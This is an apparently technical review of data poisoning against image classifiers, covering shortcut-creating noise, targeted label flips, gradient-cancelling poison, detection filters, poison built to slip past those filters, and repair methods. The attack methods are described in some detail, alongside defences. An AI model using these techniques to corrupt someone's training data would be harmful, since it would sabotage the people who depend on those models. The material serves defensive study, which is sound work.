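A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. A network that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that harmful training noise acts as a shortcut.

One test used the noise from five published attack methods without the pictures, and each noise pattern kept the label of its picture. A linear classifier fitted 91.5% of the patterns from one method and 100% from the other four, but only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise was therefore much easier to classify than the pictures.

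Yu and colleagues then built a shortcut without any optimisation. Their program assigns each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and draws a separate random point near that corner for each image. It turns each point's coordinates into faint patches 8 pixels wide and adds them to the image. This took less than three seconds for all of CIFAR-10, and training on the altered images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%.

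Every image in that experiment had different noise. Drawing noise separately for each image is therefore harmless only if the draw does not depend on the image's class. The sample-wise noise in the earlier sections meets that condition.

When Yu and colleagues varied the noise from pixel to pixel instead of in patches, accuracy stayed high under ordinary random cropping and mirroring, which disrupt fine speckle more than broad patches. This difference may also explain why Huang and colleagues' network learned something useful at first, since a convolutional network may pick up object shapes sooner than speckle that depends on exact position. With the patches, accuracy stayed low throughout training.

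The idea of a shortcut also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found that adversarial noise, computed separately for each image to raise a trained network's loss, did not stop learning. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) overturned this result in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.25% with the same general approach. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the difference to computation, since 20 optimisation steps per image fail and 250 succeed. Accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing suggests that the network had learned to attach wrong labels to real features. This could happen if, for example, the noise on cat images resembled features of dogs.

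Class-wise noise can also arise by accident. If one camera took all the pictures of a class, its faulty pixels would mark that class in the training data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making data unlearnable, notes that shortcuts may occur naturally. It also describes the One-Pixel Shortcut attack, which alters very few pixels, so a single stuck pixel might be enough to create a shortcut.

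Pretraining on other images makes a network less dependent on the damaged data. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), an older type of optimised noise kept randomly initialised networks at 11% to 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while pretrained vision transformers still exceeded 90%. The paper also introduces noise designed to defeat pretraining, which was much more effective against pretrained networks, so pretraining protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker.

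### When only part of the data carries a shortcut

Accuracy collapses to guessing only when nearly every image carries the shortcut. Huang and colleagues tested smaller fractions with error-minimising noise, which a program adjusts until the network's training loss on the altered images is close to zero. This leaves little gradient for the network to learn from the picture itself. Yu and colleagues also tested smaller fractions, using their synthetic patches. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 on the mixed CIFAR-10 set and, for comparison, on its clean part alone (the deletion baseline).

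| Study | Noise | Corrupted fraction ε | Accuracy, mixed set | Accuracy, clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | error-minimising, class-wise | 20% | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| same | same | 40% | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| same | same | 60% | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| same | same | 80% | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| same | same | 100% | 16.4 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | synthetic patches | 20% | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| same | same | 50% | 92.9 | 92.4 |
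| same | same | 80% | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| same | same | 90% | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| same | same | 100% | 13.5 | – |

When some of the images are left clean, accuracy stays close to that from training on the clean images alone, and is often slightly higher. Huang and colleagues' network lost 7.7 points compared with fully clean data when 80% of the images were altered, and 78.5 points when all of them were. The clean images prevent the collapse because they have no pattern to exploit, so the network must learn to recognise the objects to lower its loss on them. It then uses that knowledge on clean test images.

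This result depends on choosing the altered images at random. Yu and colleagues also put the noise on every image of five classes and left the other five clean. Accuracy was 93.2% on the clean classes and 2.9% on the altered ones, or about 48% overall. Half the dataset was corrupted in both experiments, but accuracy fell about 47 points when whole classes were altered and 2 points when images were chosen at random.

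Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they altered only the bird class. The network put almost all clean test images of birds in other classes, because it had learned to recognise birds by the noise. It did not mistake other animals for birds. Deleting the altered images would not help, since the network would then have no birds to learn from.

Some kinds of noise lower accuracy even when the rest of the training data is clean. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, added noise to half of the images in CIFAR-10. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding images with older types of noise raised it to 92.51%. Adding images with their own noise instead lowered it to 69.68%, about 21 points below training on the clean half alone.

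The method is designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. It estimates each image's class probabilities from the labels of other images, weighted by similarity, then changes the pixel values within a fixed limit to make those probabilities as uncertain as possible. The altered images become more like other classes but keep their original labels, so they can conflict with the clean images rather than only add an extra clue to the label.

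### Random and targeted label flips

Label flips contradict the clean data too, but random flips partly cancel out. Suppose someone replaces a fraction ε of the labels in a balanced ten-class dataset, choosing each wrong label at random. Among the cat pictures, a share 1 − ε keep the label "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on ε/9. "Cat" remains the most common label as long as

$$1-\varepsilon>\frac{\varepsilon}{9},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon<0.9.$$

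If every flip relabels a cat as a dog, "dog" becomes the most common label for cat pictures once more than half of them are flipped. In a dataset with ten equal classes, that is just over 5% of all pictures. An ideal classifier with unlimited data would then get the whole class wrong, although it could withstand nearly 90% random flips. Real networks lose accuracy at lower noise levels because they have limited data and can memorise wrong labels.

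Small fractions of untargeted label flips have reduced accuracy only slightly in experiments. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added 3% mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 training set, and a ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points of accuracy. They chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so this is only an approximate guide to random flips. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5% to 20% of labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. Two linear models lost more.

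Targeted label flips can ruin one class without a visible change in overall accuracy. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, up from about 0%, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

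Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, and cars made up 84%. If the 48 flips had been spread randomly over all recordings, only one or two would have affected trucks. By targeting trucks, Dahme changed about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set. That is well short of half, so the majority argument alone doesn't explain the failure. The large number of cars probably contributed, since predicting "car" for a hard-to-classify vehicle will usually be correct.

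The unchanged overall accuracy is harder to explain. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either accuracy on other vehicles rose by chance, or the clean network was already confusing many trucks with something other than cars. In the second case, the flips did less new damage than the 95.7% suggests. Another test supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the number of truck recordings available for training. The experiment also used only three random seeds and, judging by the percentages, about 39 test trucks.

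Even so, Dahme's main point follows from simple arithmetic. If a class makes up a share β of the test set and the damage stays within that class, then

$$\text{accuracy loss}\le\beta.$$

A classifier could fail on every truck and lose less than 3 points, although its accuracy on trucks alone would reveal the failure.

### Optimised poison at the same fraction

An attacker who computes the poison can do much more overall damage with the same number of examples. The table shows the accuracy loss when Lu, Kamath and Yu added poison equal to 3% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set. They kept all the clean images, so the added examples caused the whole loss. The gradient-cancelling result comes from their later paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

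| Poison added | Loss, small convolutional network | Loss, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with flipped labels | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| MetaPoison | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Total gradient descent ascent | 4.29 | 5.54 |
| Gradient cancelling | – | 13.73 |

For comparison, replacing 3% of the images with pure noise would lower a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 0.05 points, according to the deletion estimate. Adding noise images to a complete dataset might not lower accuracy at all.

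MetaPoison, the first optimised method in the table, was designed for attacks on individual test images, which may explain its modest effect on overall accuracy. Total gradient descent ascent adjusts the poison to account for how the network's weights will respond. Against the ResNet-18 it took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, whereas flipping labels takes almost no time.

Gradient cancelling starts from a set of bad weights, $\theta^*$, which the attacker makes by altering those of a trained network. A program then looks for poison images that satisfy

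$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*)+r\,g_{\text{poison}}(\theta^*)\approx 0,$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient and $r$ is the number of poison images per clean image. If the two terms cancel, training has no reason to move away from the bad weights. At $r$ = 0.03, the average poison gradient must be about 33 times as long as the average clean one and point the opposite way. Random noise images cannot achieve this, because their gradients point in unrelated directions.

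The 2023 paper also derives the minimum amount of poison needed to reach a given set of bad weights. For the CIFAR-10 target, the estimate was 1.29 poison images per clean image, but much smaller amounts caused most of the accuracy loss. Installing the bad weights directly lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, while retraining with 3% poison lowered it by 13.7 points and retraining with 10% lowered it by 16.4.

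These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with ordinary image files. In a separate MNIST test, keeping the poison's pixel values within the valid range reduced the loss at 3% by 39% to 51%, depending on the model. The losses without that restriction nearly match the MNIST figures in the paper's main comparison, so the CIFAR-10 poison probably contained out-of-range pixel values as well. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and has the clean training data.

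*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports large accuracy losses from even less poison, but on a simpler task. The attack adds 200 images to the 60,000 in MNIST. These images are computed to push the inputs of hidden units below zero, where a common type of unit outputs zero and stops learning. After five epochs, most of the poisoned networks reached 86% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 96% for a clean one.

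Each setting had only one run, and some networks recovered within the five epochs. Adding 2,000 poison images spread over all ten digits left accuracy near the clean level, but a smaller number, all with one label, usually did lasting harm. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that failed on a single digit would show a similar loss. The published curves show only overall accuracy, so they don't rule this out.

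Other attackers want the network to misclassify one particular image without affecting anything else. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, without changing their labels, so that a network would classify a chosen aeroplane image as a chosen wrong class. They tried 100 aeroplane images with nine wrong classes each, and repeated each attack eight times.

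The attacks succeeded 78.9% of the time on average. About 59% of the combinations worked in every trial, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials. One extra error among 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so even a successful attack of this kind has almost no effect on measured accuracy.

### The 27-point loss on CIFAR-10

A frequently repeated claim is that data poisoning can reduce image-recognition accuracy by 27%. The security company Proofpoint quotes the figure on its page *What Is Data Poisoning?* without describing the poison. The figure matches a result in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.3% to 65.1%.

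Kure and colleagues poisoned the cat and dog classes by altering 5% of labels and swapping 500 images between categories. One figure caption also mentions "noise and distortions", but the paper doesn't give their type, their strength or the number of images affected. The result therefore can't be used to measure the effect of random bit flips or Gaussian noise.

It is also too large for the poison described. Cats and dogs make up 20% of the test images, so complete failure on both would cost at most 20 points. The reported failure was far from complete. The F1 score fell to 0.58 for cats and 0.55 for dogs. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, neither of which can exceed 1, so it also sets a lower limit for recall, the share of a class's examples that the model finds:

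$$\text{recall}\ge\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

The poisoned network must therefore have recognised at least 41% of the cats and 38% of the dogs. Even if the clean network had recognised every cat and dog, these two classes could account for at most 12 of the 27 points lost. The other eight classes would have to account for the remaining 15 or more, losing an average of about 19 points each. The attack as described does not explain why a network would become so much worse at recognising ships or frogs. Different training conditions, damaged test labels or a reporting error could produce this result.

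The same paper reports that flipping 5% of the fraud labels reduced a random forest's accuracy at detecting insurance fraud from 97.2% to 74.5%. These figures are also inconsistent. The poisoned model missed 53% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest ones. For those rates to give an overall error of 25.5%, about 45% of the test claims would have to be fraudulent, but the clean model's figures imply about 20%. The workflow also appears to poison the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so some test labels may have been wrong.

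According to the abstract, defences such as anomaly detection and adversarial training restored accuracy by an average of 15% to 20%. This is not evidence that those defences work, because the results section compares only clean and poisoned models, with no defence tested, and the conclusion leaves advanced defence mechanisms to future research.

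## Finding corrupted examples

Hashing each file while the data are sound makes any later change detectable. Without those hashes, how easily corruption can be found depends on its type. Strong Gaussian noise is easy to measure, but faint noise resembles natural texture, and an attacker can design poisoned examples that pass common filters. Unless stated otherwise, the corruption in this section is random, sample-wise and confined to the inputs.

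### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and flipping one bit of the file changes about half of them. To detect corruption, a dataset's owner stores a hash of each file, then recomputes the hashes before training and compares them. A single flipped bit produces a mismatch as reliably as heavy noise does, because the probability that a random change leaves the hash intact is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

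Checksums simpler than SHA-256 are good enough to detect accidental changes. CRC-32, for example, misses about one random change in four billion. But an attacker can easily adjust an altered file so that its CRC-32 stays the same, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible.

Hashing each example separately shows which ones have changed, with no false alarms among unchanged files, while a single hash for the whole dataset shows only that something has changed. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the separate hashes take up 1.6 megabytes, about 1% of the size of the images.

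A hash cannot detect damage that occurred before it was computed. If a faulty sensor adds noise before then, the noisy file will still match its record. The check also fails if an attacker can replace both the data and the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents this because the owner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can compute a new hash for an altered file but cannot sign it without the secret key. Key theft and dishonest insiders remain risks.

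*AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and other partners, recommends digital signatures as well as checksums. Under the guidance, the owner signs the original data and each person who revises it signs the revision. Even a harmless edit such as resizing changes the hash completely, so a permanent edit goes into the database as a new entry. The training program should verify the database's certificate when it reads the data, and abort if the check fails. Once the data is loaded, error-correcting memory can repair most isolated bit flips.

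Many large image collections are only lists of web links, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can change the pictures its links lead to. The guidance estimates that effectively poisoning one such collection could cost as little as $60. It advises people who compile a list to include a hash for each item, and people who download the items to discard any that don't match. Data gathered by crawling the web at large have no original version to hash, so the guidance suggests other measures, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites.

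The guidance also recommends anomaly detection and data sanitisation before every training run. For web-scale data, however, it calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and gives no precise method.

### Invalid values and isolated specks

The range and format checks described earlier need the least computation of any kind of statistical detection, but they cannot find bit flips in 8-bit pixels, because every number from 0 to 255 is a valid grey level.

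A stricter test works for 8-bit pictures converted to 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each undamaged value is then a whole number from 0 to 255, divided by 255. A flip in any of the 23 mantissa bits produces a value outside this set, so comparing each value with the 256 valid ones finds the flip. The test misses some exponent flips, because halving or doubling a value can produce another valid grey level. The test detects Gaussian noise too, unless the noisy values were rounded back to 8 bits.

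To find bit flips in 8-bit images, a program can compare each colour value with the median of its neighbours and count the differences above, say, 100 levels. At a bit error rate of $p$ = 1%, a CIFAR-10 image has on average about 31 top-bit flips for such a test to find. Real images also contain isolated bright points, such as headlights, but these usually change the red, green and blue values together, while a flip normally changes only one. If flipping a suspicious value's top bit back makes it fit the neighbouring pixels, a bit flip is the likely cause.

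The test becomes less useful as errors become rarer. About 5% of the exposed images contain no top-bit flip at $p$ = 0.1%, and 74% contain none at 0.01%. These images are less important to find, because their values rarely change by more than 64 levels.

### Measuring the noise in one image

Gaussian noise alters nearly every pixel, so the best place to look for it is in detail too fine for most objects to produce. A standard method from signal processing uses the finest wavelet coefficients, which measure how neighbouring pixels differ. In the simplest version, a program divides the image into blocks of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and computes for each block

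$$w=\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

Without noise, $w$ is zero wherever brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate. Independent noise does not cancel, and its four terms have a total variance of $4\sigma^2$. Dividing by 2 divides the variance by 4, so the noise in $w$ has a standard deviation of exactly $\sigma$.

Edges produce a few very large coefficients, which would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. The median absolute value is much less sensitive to them. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, half of all draws lie within 0.6745σ of zero, which gives the estimate

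$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\text{median}\,|w|}{0.6745}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 256 such blocks in each of its three colour channels, which gives 768 coefficients. If the underlying image is smooth, that is enough to estimate σ = 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.004.

Natural texture is the main source of error. Suppose it alone would give an estimate of 0.02. Its variance adds to that of the noise, so the estimate becomes roughly

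$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.02^2},$$

which is 0.102 for σ = 0.1, 0.054 for σ = 0.05 and 0.022 for σ = 0.01. The first two stand out from 0.02, but the third could easily be an undamaged picture of grass.

Manual inspection is worse than this calculation at finding corrupted images when noise is moderate. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) describes images with noise of σ = 0.05 as visually unchanged.

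The estimate is too low if a noisy image is later shrunk or compressed, because both remove much of its finest detail. Clipping also lowers the estimate on black or white backgrounds. Bit flips also have little effect on the median. At $p$ = 1%, 72% of the blocks contain no flip, and the estimate for the smooth image above would rise from 0.02 to at most about 0.03. Gaussian noise of the same power would raise it to 0.061. A program therefore needs separate tests for noise and for isolated specks.

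A trained network can also be used to detect noise. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) compares two methods that use a network trained on clean images. For noisy traffic signs, the better method's detection score rose from 50.2 at the mildest of five severity levels to 94.8 at the strongest. Unlike the wavelet estimate, which uses only the image being tested, this approach requires clean images for training.

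### Distance from the class centre and from neighbours

Many general-purpose filters remove examples that lie far from the rest. The distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of $d$ numbers. Noise changes each number by $\sigma z_i$, where $z_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected squared shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma z\|^2=\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\,z_i^2=\sigma^2 d.$$

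The typical shift is therefore $\sigma\sqrt d$, so small changes in many values add up to a long distance. For $\sigma = 0.1$ (a tenth of the brightness range) and $d$ = 3,072, the shift is 5.5 and varies by only about 0.07 from one draw to the next.

Natural variation is larger still. If pixel values in a class vary around their averages with a standard deviation of about 0.25, a clean image typically lies $0.25\sqrt{3072}$, or 13.9, from the class centre. The noise points in a random direction, nearly at right angles to the image's own deviation, so the squared lengths add:

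$$\sqrt{13.9^2+5.5^2}\approx 14.9.$$

The distance increases by only 8%. Clean distances vary widely, because a high-contrast picture lies much farther from the centre than a low-contrast one. If we assume these distances have a standard deviation of 3, a threshold that flags 2% of clean images would catch only about 4% of noisy ones. At σ = 0.25 it would catch about 42%. Larger images don't help, since the noise and the natural variation both grow with $\sqrt d$.

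The wavelet test does better because it ignores the broad areas of light and dark that account for most natural variation. In the 768 fine-detail coefficients, noise of σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 2.8, compared with 0.55 for texture at the level assumed earlier. The noise is thus five times as long as the natural signal in these coefficients, compared with 0.4 times in the full image.

Nearest-neighbour filters measure each image's distance to the closest few images in the dataset. If a clean image's fifth-nearest neighbour is 8 units away, noise of σ = 0.1 raises that distance by 21%, to about 9.7. This is a clearer signal than the 8% increase in distance to the class centre, though unusual clean images also have distant neighbours. Noisy images don't form close clusters that would escape the filter, since even two copies of the same picture with independent noise would be 7.8 units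 apart.

Comparing images with their class centre does not reveal class-wise noise, because a pattern on every cat image also shifts the cat centre. Averaging the cat images exposes the pattern. Over 5,000 images, independent noise of 8 grey levels shrinks to about 0.1 level, and natural texture fades similarly, while a shared pattern stays at 8 levels. The finest coefficients of the average image would show this pattern clearly, but not broad patches like those Yu and colleagues used as shortcuts, so a thorough check has to compare coarser detail too.

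### Training loss and example scores

A filter can also remove the examples with the highest training loss. This assumes that corrupted examples are harder to fit than clean ones, which is often true only on average.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) added Gaussian noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and half of the test images. The network scored 48.9% on all test images and 43.0% on the noisy ones, which implies about 55% on the clean half. It therefore recognised many noisy images and misclassified many clean ones. The hardest images of tench, a fish, were not necessarily noisy, and some may have shown the fish in strange positions.

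Noisy examples have almost no loss once a large network has memorised them, so high loss no longer identifies them. Measuring loss early in training reduces this problem. Another solution is to judge each example with networks that did not train on it.

Data valuation methods score each training example by its usefulness. In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven of these methods on data with known noise. Their main results come from six tabular datasets, with 1,000 training examples from each. They standardised the features and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the natural variation, to 5% to 20% of the examples. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the scores into a high and a low group, and predicted that the examples in the low group were noisy.

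The F1 score used to measure success is above zero even when examples are flagged at random. If 20% of examples are corrupted and half of all examples are flagged at random, about 20% of the flagged examples will be corrupted and about half of the corrupted examples will be flagged. The harmonic mean of those two shares gives an F1 of about 0.29.

Leave-one-out scores an example by the change in accuracy when the model is retrained without it. It was little better than random scores at finding noisy features. Influence functions, which estimate a similar effect by comparing models trained with and without the example, were also little better than random. Removing one row in 1,000 usually changes accuracy too little to measure reliably. Data-OOB, which tests each example on models that did not train on it, did better than chance.

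The most successful method on noisy features came from *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023). It compares the training set with a clean validation set using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total distance. The distance between two examples combines how far apart their inputs are with how different their classes are. An example receives a bad score if giving it more weight would increase the total distance. Noise tends to increase that total because it moves examples away from the clean data.

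LAVA's performance varied widely between datasets, and it was no better than chance at finding wrong labels. Data-OOB was the best method for wrong labels, so the right choice depends on the expected kind of corruption. These rankings may not hold for models that predict quantities instead of classes. On one dataset for predicting quantities, *LossVal* (2024) reports an F1 score of 0.002 for Data-OOB on noisy features and 0.269 for a nearest-neighbour method.

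Memory also limits LAVA, because the method compares all pairs of examples. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, calculate that a full table of distances needs at least 74 gigabytes for 100,000 examples and 7,450 gigabytes for a million. SAVA compares the data in batches to avoid storing the full table.

### False alarms and the corrupted fraction

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly clean examples when corruption is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of corrupted examples and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If 5% of 50,000 examples are corrupted, it flags 2,375 of the 2,500 corrupted examples and 950 of the 47,500 clean ones, so 71% of the flagged examples are corrupted. If only 1% are corrupted, it flags 475 corrupted examples and 990 clean ones, and the share falls to 32%.

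In general, if the detector catches a share $t$ of corrupted examples and flags a share $f$ of clean ones, the corrupted share of the flagged examples is

$$\frac{\varepsilon t}{\varepsilon t+(1-\varepsilon)f}.$$

The table applies the same detector to 50,000 examples at different corrupted fractions.

| Corrupted fraction ε | Corrupted examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Corrupted share of flagged examples |
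|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,500 | 800 | 92% |
| 5% | 2,375 | 950 | 71% |
| 1% | 475 | 990 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 999 | 5% |

Discarding 950 clean images at random would lower accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points, assuming an initial error of 5% and the deletion estimate used earlier (β = 0.35). But false alarms are seldom random. A noise detector tends to flag furry animals and gravel roads, and a distance filter tends to flag rare poses. If all 950 false alarms fell in one CIFAR-10 class, that class would lose a fifth of its clean images. Counting the flagged examples in each class would reveal the problem before anyone deletes them.

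The number of flagged examples also gives an estimate of ε. If the detector flags a share $R$ of the whole dataset, then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{R-f}{t-f}.$$

In the 5% example, $R$ is 6.65%, so the formula gives ε = (6.65 − 2)/(95 − 2), or 5%. An uncorrupted dataset would still produce 1,000 flags, but the formula would correctly give ε = 0.

The estimate requires values for $t$ and $f$, which can be measured by deliberately damaging trusted images. *Data Shapley* (2019) tests its scoring method similarly, by adding Gaussian noise of known strength to 100 of 1,000 training images. The measured catch rate applies only to damage of similar strength, so the test is worth repeating at several noise levels.

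Requiring two detectors to agree could greatly reduce false alarms. If each had the rates above and their mistakes were unrelated, they would jointly flag only 19 clean examples and still catch 90% of the corrupted ones. In practice, their mistakes often coincide, because an unusual photograph can fail several tests at once.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can choose examples that pass it. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much harm any such attack could do to a simple classifier. Their defender removes outliers, then trains a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. One filter removes examples too far from the centre of their class. A second, the slab filter, measures this distance only along the line that joins the two centres.

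If the attacker adds $r$ poison examples for each clean one, and the filter accepts only examples in a region $F$, the worst-case loss is approximately at most

$$U(\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+r\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

The second term assumes that every poison example is as harmful to the model as the filter allows. Any choice of weights θ gives a valid upper bound, so the program searches for weights that make the bound small. It repeatedly finds the worst example that passes the filter for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to fit that example. The examples it finds also form an attack, which shows how close the bound is to what an attacker can achieve.

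Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks that added 30% as many poison examples as clean ones to two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. No attack raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10% respectively. But on film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have tens of thousands of word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker much more room to create poison examples that the defence accepts.

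Those results assume that the defender knows the true class centres. A real defender has to calculate them from the poisoned data, so the attacker can shift the centres, and therefore the filter. At 30% poison, this attack raised the error on the digits to 40%. At 5% or less, the digit and dog-fish tasks were still safe.

The limits hold for any examples added within the accepted region, including randomly damaged ones, but they are approximate. They assume that the training set is large enough to represent new data and that the filter removes few important clean examples. They also assume that the loss has a single valley, which is not true of neural networks.

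In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed attacks on a wider set of filters. They tested the two centre-based filters, a nearest-neighbour filter, a training-loss filter and one based on the data's main directions of variation. The last measures how much of each example lies outside the main directions, which account for 95% of the data's total squared size. Every filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

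Adding 3% optimised poison still raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attack puts many poison examples in a few places, so each has close neighbours and fitting them greatly reduces the training loss. Koh and colleagues prove that an attack on this kind of linear classifier may need only two distinct points, one in each class. To pass the centre-based filters, the attack searches for the most harmful points within the permitted distance. Koh and colleagues also tested older attacks that did not account for filters, and none got past the filters here.

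Random noise is easier to detect than a deliberate attack. Koh and colleagues describe anomaly detectors as "typically well-suited to detect independently-generated anomalous points", such as those due to natural noise. An attacker can cluster corrupted examples or place them just inside a detector's threshold, but random errors are not arranged to avoid detection. A defender can also adjust a test to the noise without the noise changing in response.

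Failing to detect random noise also tends to matter less. A good wavelet test misses mostly faint noise, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly if it is unrelated to the class. The slab filter would miss nearly all images with noise of σ = 0.1, because it measures movement along only one line, where that noise shifts an image by about 0.1 instead of the full 5.5. But the noise also barely moves these images towards the other class.

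### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Recent work on optimised poison tries to learn what an attack looks like from a few known cases. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, consisting of two clean ones from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poison. Their program compares every other image with these 22 in a feature space, where a network trained on a separate dataset places similar images close together. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poison is a weighted vote:

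$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number κ, learned in advance, sets how much extra weight the closest images get in the vote. The program removes images with a score of at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested this on attacks meant to make a network misclassify one chosen test image by altering 500 of the 50,000 training images (ε = 1%) but not their labels. The table gives the range of average results over three attack methods and three strengths. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels differ from those of their neighbours, Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC drops images whose effect on training is unlike that of other images.

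| Method | Images removed | Poison images among them, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 769 to 995 | 480 to 500 |
| Deep k-NN | 205 to 406 | 19 to 219 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24 to 105 |
| EPIC, fine-tuned networks | 9,190 to 9,290 | 374 to 481 |
| EPIC, networks trained from scratch | 19,405 to 20,174 | 57 to 60 |

After SAGE cleaned the data, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, even though it wrongly flagged only about 1% of clean images or fewer. This is the base-rate problem, which arises here because only 1% of the images were corrupted. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images.

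For networks trained from scratch, accuracy fell from about 95% without a defence to about 90% with SAGE. Removing fewer than 2% of the images should reduce accuracy by far less. All five defences in this test gave accuracies between 88% and 91%, so a difference in the training procedure seems a more likely cause than the removal of images.

When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean examples without balancing the classes, the program wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images, compared with about 200 when they balanced them in the same test. Errors in verification can be just as serious. In earlier work they cite, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another detector worse than chance, and 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poison images whose labels were unchanged.

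Verified bad examples are easy to get for random noise, because a defender can make as many as needed by adding noise to clean images. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, used a similar design against deliberate attacks. They trained ordinary classifiers on features from a pretrained network to separate altered images from clean ones. In an evaluation on 176,200 images with three types of attack, a support vector machine performed best. The same design could probably learn to recognise Gaussian noise or bit flips, but when the form of the noise is known, the wavelet and speck tests need less computation and no training.

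## Deleting or repairing corrupted examples

The best remedy for a corrupted training example is to replace it with a verified clean copy. If there is no clean copy, a median filter repairs isolated pixel errors well, but smoothing away Gaussian noise has made networks less accurate in several tests. Deleting an example raises accuracy only if that example misleads the network. The corruption in this section is random and unrelated to the example's class, except in the part on generative models, which covers optimised data poisoning.

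### Choosing a remedy

Restoring a clean copy recovers the whole example, provided that the copy was made before the damage, which a matching hash can confirm. If an undamaged file is flagged by mistake, restoring it does no harm because the copy is identical.

If there is no clean copy, the best choice depends on how much each version of the example is worth in training. Suppose a clean example is worth 1, a deleted one 0, the damaged one $w$ and the repaired one $w_r$. Repairing the example gives the best accuracy if $w_r$ is greater than both $w$ and 0, and deleting it does if $w$ and $w_r$ are both negative. Otherwise it is best to leave the example alone. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that even heavily corrupted MNIST digits can be worth keeping.

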